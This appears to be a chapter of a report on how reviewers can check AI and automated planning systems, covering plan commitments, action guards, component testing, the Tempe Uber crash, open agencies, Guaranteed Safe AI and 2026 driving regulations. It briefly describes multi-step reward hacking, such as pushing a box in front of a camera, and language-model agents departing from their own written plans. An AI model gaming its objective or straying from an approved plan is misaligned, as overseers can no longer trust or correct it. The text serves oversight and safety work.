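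A reviewer can learn more by storing many forecasts and checking how often the system did what it had forecast one, five or ten steps earlier. Frequent differences may mean that the model is poor, the horizon is short or the environment is hard to predict. Close agreement shows only that the searches are consistent, since they may all contain the same mistake.

Designers can also turn the forecast into a commitment, so that the system follows an approved plan and has to ask again before departing from it. In the Tiger problem, a reviewer might approve a plan in which the agent listens twice and, if both growls come from the same door, opens the other one. If the growls disagree, the agent listens twice more and applies the same rule, and if the second pair also disagrees, it stops and asks. A pair of growls disagrees with probability 0.255, so the agent has to ask in 0.255², or about 6.5%,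 of games. If the plan covered only the first pair, the agent would have to ask in about a quarter of games.

This works well because the agent can easily tell when its plan has run out. But most tasks have no complete list of observations, so something has to decide whether the situation still fits the plan. Magentic-UI uses a language model to decide. The reviewer then has to judge how reliably the system detects a departure from the plan, which is again a question about the procedure.

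A commitment to ask for approval also works only when there is time to ask. A car at 45 miles per hour travels 20 metres every second, so it can't wait for a person to approve a new route around an obstacle.

### Actions that are dangerous by themselves

Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are easy to recognise as harmful or irreversible without knowing the plan behind them. A reviewer can list such actions before the run and require the system to ask permission before taking any of them, as Magentic-UI's action guard does.

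However, a list of actions can't cover harm that comes from combining ordinary steps. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as hacking that requires at least two steps together, none of which is enough alone. Pushing a box in front of the camera looks like any other push. In the scalar example from the section on model predictive control, the input that made failure unavoidable at x = 0.9 was zero, the mildest input available.

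To catch such steps, the check has to consider the state as well as the action and have a model of what can follow. Some of the shields described earlier do this, while others apply a rule that engineers fitted to recorded decisions. Either way, a reviewer has to ask whether the model or rule is right.

Before the run, a reviewer can judge the procedure together with any approved plans, forbidden actions and points at which the system must ask permission. These additions limit what the procedure can do, and the reviewer has to work out when they might fail.

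### Testing each part of the procedure

A reviewer can test most parts of a planning procedure separately, but each test has blind spots.

| Part | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Compare its predictions with recorded outcomes | Rare events, and the effects of actions the system never took |
| Belief update | Check how often the agent was right when it was 97% sure, and replay recorded sensor data | Errors in unusual situations, which the average hides |
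| Objective | Ask people to rank pairs of outcomes, and compare their ranking with the objective's | Outcomes that nobody thought to include |
| Horizon and leaf values | Search again from the same beliefs with twice the horizon | Consequences beyond both horizons |
| Time budget | Repeat the searches with half the time, or on a busy computer | Delays that occur only in real use |
| Randomness | Repeat the search from the same belief with new random numbers | Actions too rare to appear in the sample |
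| Fallback | Make the solver fail or switch off a sensor | Faults that do not trigger the fallback, and people who react differently outside a test |

A reviewer can find common errors in the model from records much sooner than rare ones. If a Tiger agent's model sets the accuracy of growls at 85% when it is really 70%, a record of 100 growls will usually be enough to show the mistake, provided the reviewer knows where the tiger was each time. But a breakdown that happens once in 10,000 uses may not appear in the record, just as a rare belief may not appear in a record of a planner's decisions.

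Comparing a planner with one that has twice the horizon can give false reassurance. In the scalar example, the planners with horizons of one and two steps both move from 0.9 to 1.8. A reviewer who compared them at 0.9 would find no difference, although both are heading for a dead end.

A reviewer can repeat a search to put an upper limit on how often it chooses a rare action. If 300 searches from the same belief never choose a certain action, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its probability from that belief is below 1%. However, at three decisions a second, an action chosen 1% of the time would still occur about every 33 seconds.

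Testing the parts separately can also miss faults that become dangerous only in combination.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the software's decisions from the car's data.

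The software continually updated its motion plan. It labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for that label, such as following a traffic lane. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's past positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

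| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
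| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds as she walked across the road, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded its record of her movement. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software combined that record with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

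Each motion plan was reasonable if its prediction was right. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the object would be outside the car's path. It then planned to steer around a stationary object, and 0.3 seconds later the car could no longer do so. A reviewer shown one of the earlier plans would have had little reason to object, because the fault was in how the software updated its predictions from one plan to the next. Replaying a recording of a person walking, and changing the object's label during the replay, would have exposed this fault.

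The emergency rule had a separate fault. The software limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how fast the braking could increase. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software did not brake for one second, in case of a false alarm, and gave the operator no warning at that point. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

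If an obstacle stays in the way, the car must brake harder after a one-second wait. So if the software could not prevent a collision within its limits before the wait, it still could not afterwards. A reviewer could have worked out from the rule that, unless the software found another path, the car would only slow gradually in the cases that needed the hardest braking.

At the car's speed, a full stop within those limits takes about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but did not classify her as fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

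The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

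The operator was the system's main fallback, in the position of a reviewer who has to approve every action during the run. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The NTSB describes prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a system closely because it seems to work. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking. A review of the procedure has to include any fallback, including a human one.

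After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It also allowed full braking within the software's limits to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

### Drexler's open agencies

Some researchers propose designs meant to leave a readable plan. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for what he calls *open agencies*. An open agency divides planning and action among several systems, whereas advanced AI is usually pictured as a single agent that has goals, plans privately and acts. In Drexler's design, some models propose plans, others compare and criticise them, and further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Separate monitoring guides changes to the plan.

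Drexler wants plans to be "externalized and interpretable". One component writes the plan and another carries it out, so the plan has to exist in a form both can use. He adds that people may also be able to read it, with caveats, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

An open agency can still replan, but each change produces a new written plan that a reviewer can compare with the old one. This addresses the problem that a replanning system commits only to its next action, which leaves a reviewer no plan to read. However, the written plan may omit something a person would need to know, and the components may not follow it. Language-model agents often depart from their own written plans, as described earlier.

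The proposal is meant for slow, complex work. Drexler accepts that single agents may work efficiently and without problems on narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving and board games. His examples for open agencies include building a factory and developing a drug, where people have days or weeks to read a revised plan, so reviewing it during the run causes relatively little delay.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

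Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to prove properties of a system's behaviour without requiring a readable plan. Their approach has three components:

- A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

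The verifier can check either the replanning system or its individual outputs, and the system can remain a black box. This could give reviewers a guarantee about the system without a list of what it would do in every situation. The predictive safety filter described earlier is a small example of checking outputs, since it looks for a safe backup plan before applying each input.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems. They give the example of an automated car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. It would take about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The result could also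 stop applying if other drivers began to behave more aggressively around automated cars, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out.

A proof has a similar weakness, because it applies to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least

$$
(1-\varepsilon)^n
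$$

For a planner that decides three times a second for an hour, n is 10,800. An ε of one in a million gives a probability of at least 98.9%, but an ε of one in 10,000 gives only 34%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want people to be able to audit the relevant parts of the model or monitor them while the system runs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models by how much safety they could provide. The lowest rank has no explicit model. The next is a trained black-box simulator, where V-JEPA 2-AC's learned model seems to belong. Higher ranks include causal models that human experts have fully audited and models proven to be correct simplifications of the laws of physics.

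One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is less convincing, because people might not be able to audit the system's model.

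They suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible actions and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. In the Tempe case, such a model could have assumed that any object near the road, whatever its label, might start crossing at walking pace. The car would then have had to slow for the woman much earlier, but also for many people who had no intention of crossing. Robust model predictive control has the same drawback when the designer chooses a large bound on disturbances.

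### Safety cases for automated driving

Regulators of automated driving have chosen to require less than proof of safety. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation on 24 June 2026. Both centre on a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The rules do not set a single performance score that every vehicle must reach.

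Under the proposed Global Technical Regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must also run a safety management system, which covers how the company identifies and controls risks. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor and report on vehicles after they go on sale. Together, these requirements cover the procedure, samples of its behaviour and the company responsible for it. They would have applied to several weaknesses the NTSB found at Uber, including poor risk assessment.

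A safety case can still leave out a fault that nobody considered. A manufacturer could present good evidence about how its software labels objects and how it brakes, yet never examine what happens to an object's history when the label changes. The quality of the review depends on whether the assessor asks for evidence on that point.

The rules for assessors are still developing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, the UK submitted a paper in September 2026 that lists requirements with no corresponding provision for assessing them. A guidance document on interpreting the rules is due for adoption in March 2027. Stefano Ammirati, the FIA's advocacy director, describes the rules in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the start of an evolving framework, not final validation of the technology.

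UN Regulation No. 185 had also not completed its legal process at the time of the June vote. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object. The Regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. The United States is updating separate voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

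Monitoring after sale can help regulators find what the first review missed, but crashes are too rare to be the only signal. The European Commission has tested warning signs such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash is compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the crash scores as riskier about 88% of the time using distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83% of the time using time to collision.

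*End-to-end* driving systems, a newer design, could make the procedure harder to review. In these systems, a single AI model handles everything from reading the sensors to choosing what the car does. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider whether they need their own requirements. Japan raised concerns about how little people can see of the systems' decisions, how hard it is to reproduce their behaviour, and how investigators would find the cause of an accident. The NTSB could trace the fault in Tempe because Uber's software recorded each label and predicted path separately, but an end-to-end system may have no such intermediate results to record.
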